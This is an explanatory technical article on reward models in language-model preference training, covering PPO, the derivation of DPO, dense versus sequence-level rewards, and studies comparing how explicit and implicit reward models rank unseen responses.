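# Reward models and dense rewards in preference training of language models, and whether they improve generalisation

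## Preference training, and where a reward signal enters it

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually also to imitate a set of good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In preference training it learns from comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better. The label may come from a person or from another language model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The better response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, while the worse one advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it.

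Preference labels are often easier to collect than expert answers, but each one provides only one bit of information about two texts that may be hundreds of words long. It doesn't indicate which words made the difference.

Until 2023, developers usually used preference labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained a second model to score responses, then adjusted the language model so that its responses scored higher. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this without the second model. Its method, DPO, reduces preference training to one loss on a fixed dataset. In *Lecture 6* of his course, Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that nobody found data and settings that made DPO work until about the autumn. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted a wave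 of research. Researchers have since debated whether dropping the second model has drawbacks, and whether a reward that grades parts of a response would work better than one that grades the whole.

### From pairs to scores

Getting from labels to scores takes some assumption about how judges choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a judge picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ at

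$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. One route to the formula, which Zeng and colleagues take from older work on how people choose between options, supposes that the judge perceives each score with some random error and picks whichever looks higher. The model therefore leaves room for labels that go the wrong way. It also has a property on which DPO depends entirely: only the difference between scores counts. Add 10 to the score of every response to a prompt and no probability changes.

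An explicit reward model is a neural network fitted to this formula. The usual construction, as Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from a language model and adds a small output layer, which reads the network's internal state at the last token of the response and returns one number. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) Training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

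with $y_w$ for the response that won the comparison and $y_l$ for the one that lost. The loss falls as the winner's lead grows. Most developers make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

The reward model's output is meaningful only at the last token. Training does not constrain the values at earlier tokens, so word-by-word grades have to come from another source. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a close reproduction of an early experiment in training models to summarise Reddit posts, reports the values that a one-billion-parameter reward model returns at each token of one summary. They are nearly all negative, as low as about −7, until the end-of-text token, where the model returns 0.65.

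With a reward model in hand, RLHF adjusts the policy, which is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards text unlike anything in the comparisons, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, and the learned reward could keep rising while true quality stalled or fell. This failure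 is called over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since a policy trained on reward alone could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

### What PPO does with the score

A response is a string of discrete choices, so no gradient can flow from its score back through sampling. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning, and for years the default algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which dates from 2017. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes its training loop. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model or critic, estimates how much reward is still to come after each partial response. PPO compares these estimates with what followed to compute an advantage for each token, which is positive if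 the response turned out better from that point than the critic had predicted. It raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. It also clips the update. In a common setting, once a token's probability has moved 20% from its value at sampling time, moving it further in the same direction does not improve the training objective. The loop then repeats with fresh responses from the updated policy.

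This kind of training is on-policy, meaning that it uses responses sampled from the current model and not from an old dataset. It takes a lot of compute because it involves four networks (policy, critic, reward model and reference model) and because sampling is slow. In the experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), sampling responses took up more than 95% of PPO's training time.

PPO expects a reward after every action. In text generation an action is the choice of one token, and the reward model supplies one number for the whole response. Implementations bridge the gap in a simple way. For a response of $T$ tokens, they set

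$$r_t=\begin{cases}-\beta\log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} & t<T,\\[2ex] r(x,y)-\beta\log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} & t=T,\end{cases}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Every token pays its share of the KL penalty, and the last one also collects the entire learned reward.

PPO implementations usually apply the reward model's score only at the end of a response and combine it with per-token KL penalties. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) points to this practice in two open-source training libraries, OpenRLHF and TRL. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* gives the same formula for its own code, and *Back to Basics* (2024) describes PPO in the same terms. In PyTorch's torchtune library, the function *get_rewards_ppo* takes one reward-model score per response, defined at the last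 valid token, and combines it with per-token KL terms. A textbook from August 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still calls the arrangement usual. In a worked example from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the list of rewards for one summary has 4.50 at the end marker and only KL penalties elsewhere. TRL's current PPO trainer follows that paper's implementation, according to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation.

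The penalty for distance from the reference model is the only part of PPO's reward that is dense, meaning that it arrives at many points within a response. The reward model's estimate of what judges like comes as a single score at the end.

### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the same objective and asks what its solution looks like. Suppose the reward function $r$ is given. Define a new distribution that takes the reference model and tilts it towards high reward:

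$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ is there to make the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

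Substituting this expression for $r$ into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_r)$ for each prompt. The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when the policy equals $\pi_r$. The tilted distribution $\pi_r$ therefore maximises the objective for that reward.

This is of little practical use on its own, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size Zeng and colleagues give for Llama 3, there are about $10^{51}$ responses of just ten tokens.

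The way out is the property of the Bradley-Terry model noted above. The preference probability needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. It appears once in each reward, with the same value, and subtraction removes it:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

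What remains on the right is made of probabilities that a language model computes in one pass. The last step is to put the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi_r$ and to fit it to the labels exactly as one would fit a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

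The quantity that now plays the part of the reward is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

the implicit reward. Any DPO-trained model defines one, together with its reference model. It can score responses that neither model wrote, which makes it possible to test it side by side with an explicit reward model. Because $\beta\log Z(x)$ has dropped out, its values support comparisons between responses to one prompt but not between prompts.

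A gradient step on the loss raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. Each pair is weighted by $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, so pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly get the most weight. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the language model could degenerate.

They also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent that can be written in this form. Two rewards are equivalent here if their difference depends only on the prompt. If DPO and RLHF share an objective and can express the same rewards, they should produce the same policy given unlimited data, perfect optimisation and judges whose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Any lasting difference between them must come from practice falling short of those conditions. For example, many reward functions fit a finite dataset equally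 well, and a reward model with a small output layer may settle on a different one than a language model that has to shift the probabilities of thousands of tokens.

### A small example

Generation proceeds one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the implicit reward of a response is also a sum, with one term per token:

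$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Take a DPO model trained with $\beta=0.5$ and one preference pair in which each response is three tokens long. The log-ratios, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, are invented.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response, log-ratio | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
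| Chosen response, reward | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Rejected response, log-ratio | −1.0 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Rejected response, reward | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

A log-ratio of 1.2 means that training has made the token about 3.3 times as probable as it was under the reference model. The margin between the two responses is 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(1.4)$, or about 0.80. Before training, the policy and reference model were identical, so every log-ratio was zero and the same calculation gave 0.50. Training has also reduced the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to about 0.2.

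Of the numbers in the table, only the margin affects the DPO loss, so the loss would have been the same had the chosen response's rewards been 0, 0 and 0.8. The arithmetic alone does not show that the second token's −0.2 measures that token's quality. Some methods do interpret it that way, and the argument for this interpretation belongs with the discussion of Reinforced Token Optimization, the algorithm that Zhong and colleagues built on it.

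In the same example, a sequence-level reward gives the chosen response a single 0.8, while a token-level reward gives it 0.6, −0.2 and 0.4. A segment-level reward lies in between. If the first two tokens form a phrase and the third stands alone, the segments earn 0.4 and 0.4, and the second token's apparent fault no longer shows. Segments can be phrases, sentences or steps in an argument. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, use the term step-level for methods that treat each step of a chain of reasoning as one action. Labels for single steps exist in mathematics, where process reward models learn to mark each step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. Such labels are hard to get for ordinary conversation, so most dense rewards there have to be learned from comparisons of whole responses. One way to do this is to keep the Bradley-Terry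 formula and replace each response's score with the sum of its token rewards, as Zhong and colleagues do.

Now suppose that an explicit reward model agreed with the totals in the table. Leaving aside the KL penalty, PPO would give the three tokens of the chosen response rewards of 0, 0 and 0.8. The first two tokens would still get a signal from the critic, which predicts the final reward. Say it predicts 0.2 before the first token, 0.6 after it and 0.3 after the second. The changes from one prediction to the next, with the actual reward of 0.8 at the end, are +0.4, −0.3 and +0.5, so the second token looks like a mistake. But PPO adds to each change all the later ones, each multiplied by a factor $\lambda$ for every step it is away. With $\lambda=0.95$, the value in both *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and the default in TRL, the resulting advantages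 are 0.57, 0.18 and 0.50. PPO therefore mildly encourages the second token, because the response as a whole ended well.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a response earned its score. The critic has to learn this from end-of-response scores alone, and its estimates grow noisy when responses are long. The case for dense rewards is that a usable token reward would provide this information directly. The main doubt is whether it would add anything, because *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes the trained critic as already acting, in effect, like a per-token reward model. A dense reward helps only if its token scores are better than the critic's, and a wrong token reward adds a source of error that the single final score did not have.

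The usual argument for dense rewards is that sparse rewards make learning harder, as Zhong and colleagues put it. This is also a narrower claim than that dense rewards improve generalisation. Making learning easier could let the policy reach the same result sooner or reach a better one, and a training curve that stops early cannot show which.

### Three meanings of generalisation

Papers on preference training use the word generalisation for at least three things, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

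The narrowest is ranking: given two responses that were not in the training data, does the reward put the better one on top? This is a property of a scorer, whether an explicit reward model or the implicit reward of a DPO model, and researchers measure it as accuracy on held-out pairs. The reproduction of the summarisation experiment offers a clean instance. Its reward models learned from pairs of Reddit summaries. On unseen pairs from the same project they agreed with the human label 63%, 67% and 69% of the time, at sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. On pairs of summaries of news articles, a kind of text absent from their training, the figures were almost identical. The drop that one would fear from a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the material in training and the material met later, did not appear. (The 80% in the toy example, by contrast, concerns a pair that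 the model has trained on. It measures fit.)

Measuring the quality of the policy's responses to new prompts tests the whole training procedure. A good scorer does not guarantee good responses, because the policy may learn to produce responses that the scorer misjudges, and at 69% accuracy there are many of these. Training with a mediocre scorer can still work, since it may use only the scorer's coarse, reliable judgements.

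Generalisation in the most demanding sense is transfer to other kinds of task, as when a model trained on preferences between chat answers also gets better at arithmetic, code or refusing dangerous requests. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tests for this on factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Preference training of a Tülu 2 model on UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons labelled by GPT-4, changed the scores by very different amounts, and an average over the six categories would hide most of this variation. Truthfulness rose from 56.6 to 69.3 and instruction following from 44.2 to 52.8. Reasoning rose by about three points and coding by less than one, while factual knowledge did not improve (55.4 before, 55.3 after).

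Much of the evidence on dense rewards comes from three chat benchmarks, all of which use a strong language model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to a set of instructions with those of a fixed baseline model and reports how often the judge prefers the model's answers. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the length-controlled win rate, which statistically corrects for this, is the more useful figure. Arena-Hard also reports wins against a fixed baseline, using prompts selected from real users' queries for their difficulty. MT-Bench uses questions with a follow-up, and papers usually quote its average grade out of ten, though it also has a version that compares two answers. The judge's prompt for that version, which Lambert reprints, includes an explicit instruction not to let length influence the verdict, but AlpacaEval's need for a statistical correction suggests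 that such instructions are not enough to remove the bias.

All three benchmarks concern the second meaning, since they grade a policy's replies to prompts outside its training set. They do not test the ranking of given pairs, and they are weak evidence of transfer because preference datasets such as UltraFeedback consist largely of similar requests. The judge may also favour the same kinds of answer as the training labels. If one GPT-4 model labelled the pairs and another grades the benchmark, a higher win rate may reflect a closer match to the preferences of GPT-4 models as much as better answers.

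### Three changes that travel together

A comparison between PPO and DPO tests several things at once, not only whether a reward model helps.

| | RLHF with PPO | Standard DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | Separate, explicit reward model | Implicit reward of the policy |
| Responses used in training | Sampled from the policy as it learns | Fixed dataset |
| Where the learned reward falls | Last token, after which a critic spreads credit | One loss on whole responses |

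Manning's *Direct-alignment algorithms* notes that direct methods such as DPO are much simpler to run because they use neither a reward model nor online optimisation. DPO's derivation assumes response pairs sampled from the reference model, but in practice people reuse public datasets of responses from other models. In such cases, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses to reduce the distribution shift. The policy also moves away from the fixed dataset during training, and no new labels are added to correct it. In PPO, by contrast, the reward model keeps scoring the policy's current outputs, though its scores may be wrong.

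The survey by Xiao and colleagues has a fuller table of this sort, which rates RLHF as strong and DPO as weak on prompts that differ from the training data. The survey attributes the gap to RLHF's explicit reward model. Tests of the two kinds of reward on unseen responses, without any policy training, give this explanation some support. Comparisons of complete pipelines cannot support it, because the sampling differs as well. The survey also classifies RLHF as token-level optimisation and DPO as instance-level. These labels fit the updates, since RLHF's critic estimates value at each token, but they are misleading about the reward, because the preference signal in the standard form of both methods applies to the whole response.

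In principle, the three changes are independent. A separate reward model can label pairs for DPO without any reinforcement learning. DPO can train on pairs sampled from the current policy, as several online variants do. A token-level reward can be used in PPO, or in a DPO-style loss on a fixed dataset without sampling. Density is the only one of the three that the usual comparison between PPO and DPO does not vary, so a better result for PPO is not evidence for token-level rewards. An experiment to test density would need to keep the prompts, the sampling and the source of the reward fixed, and change only which tokens receive the reward.

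## Explicit and implicit reward models tested on unseen responses

An explicit reward model and a DPO-trained policy can start from the same network, learn from the same preference pairs and minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss. Comparing how well the two score responses, before any further policy training, separates the effect of the reward's source from the effects of sampling and dense rewards.

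Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made the first systematic comparison of this kind. They trained one explicit reward model and one DPO model for every combination of three instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) and three datasets. The datasets were UltraFeedback; HH-RLHF, with about 115,000 human judgements on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude; and Arena, with about 22,000 human judgements from the website Chatbot Arena. They tested both models on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets, which ranged from chat to summaries of Reddit posts.

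On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, which is about what chance would produce. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments. Its lead on these datasets averaged 3 percentage points, with a maximum of 7. The accuracies below, in per cent, are averages over three runs.

| Model | Trained on | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
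|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
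| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

For Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward model scored 3.6 points higher than the explicit one on held-out pairs from the training dataset, but 2 points lower on other data. The held-out score therefore did not predict which model would generalise better.

In the table, Gemma-2B trained on HH-RLHF lost 6.7 points of accuracy with an explicit reward and 11.1 with an implicit one when tested on other datasets. Some of that drop may come from noisier labels rather than the distribution shift. The explicit model was more accurate on unfamiliar pairs, but both models misjudged about a third of them.

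Changing the dataset alters the prompts, responses and labellers all at once, so Lin and colleagues ran two narrower tests with Gemma-2B. For the prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with the same labellers judging both. For the response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit model ranked responses more accurately than the implicit one in both tests. The response shift more closely matches policy training, where the prompts can stay the same while the policy's answers keep changing.

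Their conclusion that the implicit reward "consistently underperforms" is a little too strong for their data. When Gemma-2B was trained on Arena, its implicit reward ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and from Nectar, another chat dataset, about one point better than the explicit model did. On RewardBench, a standard collection of test pairs for reward models, the implicit reward scored 60.1% after Arena training and the explicit model scored 56.3%. After training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, the explicit model was six or seven points ahead.

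Two later comparisons agree with the main result. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) trained scorers on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using the same data and starting checkpoint for each. The explicit model did better than the implicit one even on held-out pairs from the training distribution. A third scorer, which used the policy's log-probability without subtracting the reference model's, did better than the implicit model but worse than the explicit one. Each scorer then picked the best of N summaries sampled from a policy. As N grew, the scorers that fit held-out pairs better also picked better summaries.

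Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested released models on a different skill. Each item in their benchmark has four responses to one request, which differ in traits such as formality and conciseness, and a prompt that makes only one of them appropriate. The 8-billion-parameter explicit reward model of the Tülu 3 family ranked the appropriate response higher in 62.7% of pairs, and the DPO model with the same backbone did so in 55.4%, where guessing gives 50%. When picking one response out of four, the explicit model was right 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%, where guessing gives 25%. Zhou and Li did not train the two models as a matched pair, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

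### Why the implicit reward depends on exact wording

The gap between explicit and implicit reward models is odd, given how much they share. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the last step of the computation.

A language model works in two stages. A large network, the backbone, turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden representation, $h$. A matrix $U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, then turns $h$ into a probability for every possible next token. An explicit reward model replaces $U$ with a single vector $u$ and applies it to the representation of the whole prompt and response:

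$$r_{\mathrm{EX}}(x,y)=\langle u,\,h_{x,y}\rangle .$$

The angle brackets mean an inner product, which is large and positive when two vectors point the same way. The implicit reward keeps $U$ and sums the log-probabilities of the tokens.

Now take one gradient step on a training pair with prompt $x$, winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$. How does the step change the score of some other response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$? To get a readable answer, Razin and colleagues held the backbone fixed, so that training changes only $u$ in the explicit model and only $U$ in the implicit one. For the explicit model the change is

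$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{EX}}(x',y')=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{x',y'},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g=\sigma(r(x,y_l)-r(x,y_w))$ is the weight of the pair, which is large when the model ranks it incorrectly. The score of $y'$ rises if its representation is closer to the winner's than to the loser's. Individual tokens do not appear in the formula, and representations in a pretrained model largely encode meaning, so the update can raise the score of a response that shares no words with the winner.

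For the implicit reward, the change is approximately

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{IM}}(x',y')\approx\eta\,g\,\beta^2\,\big[S(y_w)-S(y_l)\big],\qquad S(v)=\sum_{k}\sum_{m}\rho_{k,m}(v)\,\big\langle h_{x',y'_{<k}},\,h_{x,v_{<m}}\big\rangle .$$

The sums compare every position $k$ in the new response with every position $m$ in the training response $v$. Each comparison again contains an inner product of representations, this time of the text before the two tokens. But a coefficient multiplies it, and the coefficient depends on the tokens themselves:

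$$\rho_{k,m}(v)=\mathbb{1}[y'_k=v_m]-\pi_\theta(y'_k\mid x,v_{<m})-\pi_\theta(v_m\mid x',y'_{<k})+\big\langle \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x',y'_{<k}),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,v_{<m})\big\rangle .$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The next two subtract the probability of each token in the other's context. The last measures how similar the two next-token distributions are.

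As an invented example, suppose that two contexts are alike and that in both the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and "sure" a probability of 0.4, with the remaining 0.1 spread thinly over many tokens. The winner in the training pair has "yes" at this point. If the new response also has "yes", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.41, and the step pushes its reward up. If it has "sure", the coefficient is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.41 = −0.49, and the step pushes its reward down, although the two words mean the same here. This happens because next-token probabilities must add up to 1, so making "yes" more probable takes probability away from its most likely alternatives, which are often synonyms.

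This is one term among many, so a paraphrase that shares most of its tokens with the winner may still gain overall. The risk is greatest when two responses have similar meanings but few words in common. It could also affect methods that use the implicit reward as a training signal, such as Reinforced Token Optimization.

Razin and colleagues proved a stark version of the result for a simplified case. They assumed that:

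- the backbone stays fixed;
- every response in the training set is a single token;
- both kinds of scorer are able to rank all the training pairs correctly;
- gradient descent uses a sufficiently small learning rate.

Both scorers then come to fit the training pairs perfectly. On test pairs made of tokens that never occurred as training responses, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 0.5 throughout training, however good the representations are. The explicit model eventually ranks at least as many of these pairs correctly as $u^*$, the vector that separates the training winners from the losers by the widest margin.

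In the proof for the implicit reward, a one-token winner and a one-token loser follow the same prompt, so the term that normalises the probabilities cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The gradient therefore changes only the rows of $U$ that belong to those two tokens. Rows for unseen tokens keep their starting values, so the difference between two unseen tokens' rewards stays at zero, and this tie counts as half a correct answer. In longer responses, the winner and loser no longer share a context once their tokens differ, so the normalising terms don't cancel and the theorem doesn't apply as it stands. The theorem's guarantee for the explicit model also depends on the backbone's representations, because poor ones would give a $u^*$ that ranks few unseen pairs correctly.

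### From eight sentences to real preference data

Razin and colleagues next dropped both simplifications, training whole networks on responses of several tokens. They trained on 80 prompts that ask whether the model agrees with some statement, and kept 40 more for testing. The winning responses were four handwritten sentences of agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the losing ones were four of disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". After training, both kinds of reward model ranked these sentences perfectly on the training and test prompts.

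Then the researchers replaced the responses with paraphrases, such as "My response would be absolutely" for a preferred response and "I lean toward nope" for a rejected one. The explicit reward models, built on four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, still had an accuracy of 1. The accuracy of the implicit reward models fell to 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on the new ones.

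A scorer that had learned nothing about the paraphrases would get half of them right. An accuracy near zero means that training had lowered the implicit reward for the paraphrased agreements, which negative coefficients can do. The set-up was extreme, with eight sentences and 50 passes over the data, so it demonstrates the mechanism but does not show how much accuracy is lost on ordinary preference data.

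Razin and colleagues trained scorers from six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. One set learned from 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and another from 1,000 pairs in RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They tested two kinds of distribution shift separately. Under a token-level shift, the wording changes but the content stays similar. They created this shift by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. Under a domain shift, the task changes, for example from chat to mathematics. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

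| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Unseen UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Unseen RewardMATH pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

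The most striking result is in mathematics, where the explicit and implicit reward models were both almost perfect on RewardMATH, but the implicit one did little better than guessing on pairs from another dataset. Razin and colleagues class this change of dataset as a token-level shift, but more than the wording may have changed.

The chat results fit the theory less well. Under paraphrase and translation, the explicit model lost 8.7 points and the implicit reward only 4.4, which narrowed a gap that was mostly present before any deliberate shift. Razin and colleagues argue that unseen responses from the same dataset are already a mild token-level shift, because they cover familiar kinds of content in new words. That is plausible, but Lin and colleagues found no such gap on familiar data. One difference is that Lin and colleagues used more training data, about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs.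 A smaller training set covers fewer of the words in new responses, which matters for a scorer that learns about particular words.

The explicit reward model's advantage disappeared under domain shift. After training on chat, the implicit reward model scored higher on RewardBench's mathematics pairs (73.7% against 51.3%) and code pairs (83.0% against 75.4%), and the two tied on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, the implicit model scored higher on code (74.0% against 60.4%), and neither model did better than chance on chat. Razin and colleagues do not determine the cause.

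This finding may not hold with more data. Lin and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which cover mathematics and code. The explicit model scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%. After training on Arena, the smallest of their three training datasets, the implicit reward did better, with 73.6% against 62.0%. Perhaps an explicit model needs a large and varied set of pairs before its judgements transfer to mathematics. Neither paper varies only the amount of data, so this is a guess.

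Razin and colleagues also tested whether two other differences between explicit and implicit reward models caused the gap. An explicit model reads only the final representation, while an implicit reward uses the representations of all the partial responses. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Training explicit models on the representation of every token did not close the gap, and neither did removing the reference model from the implicit reward.

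### Whether generating is harder than verifying

A rival explanation starts from the observation in computer science that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A DPO model uses the same network to write answers and to score them. If it has to learn to write good answers before it can score them well, its task is harder than that of an explicit reward model, which only has to learn to score.

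Swamy and colleagues make the main case for such an asymmetry in preference training, though they are concerned with the quality of policies. They argue that a simple reward function takes fewer examples to learn than its optimal policy. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies. To show that summaries are easier to judge than to write, they varied the size of the explicit reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one gave no clear improvement.

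Razin and colleagues accept that the asymmetry may matter for policies, but they reject it as an explanation for poor ranking. Their argument is that an implicit reward measures how far a response's probability has moved from the reference model's, not how high it is. Suppose that a task has correct and incorrect answers, and call an implicit reward a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. They proved that such a verifier can exist even when the total probability of correct answers satisfies

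$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x)\;\le\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x)\,e^{\delta/\beta}$$

for every prompt. With $\beta=0.01$ and a margin of 0.05, the factor $e^{\delta/\beta}$ is about 148. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new model could rank every pair correctly and still succeed only about once in seven million.

The theorem shows that such a verifier is possible, not that training will find one. Razin and colleagues tested whether it would, using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but finding one becomes very hard as networks grow, unless P equals NP. Each prompt described a network of ten points. The winning response listed the points in an order that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the losing response in an order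 that did not. They trained both kinds of scorer from Pythia-1B on 1,000 examples and tested them on 200 new ones.

The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, and the explicit reward model ranked 98.0% correctly. When the researchers sampled one route per prompt from the model behind the implicit reward, none of the routes was a correct cycle, even for networks in its training set.

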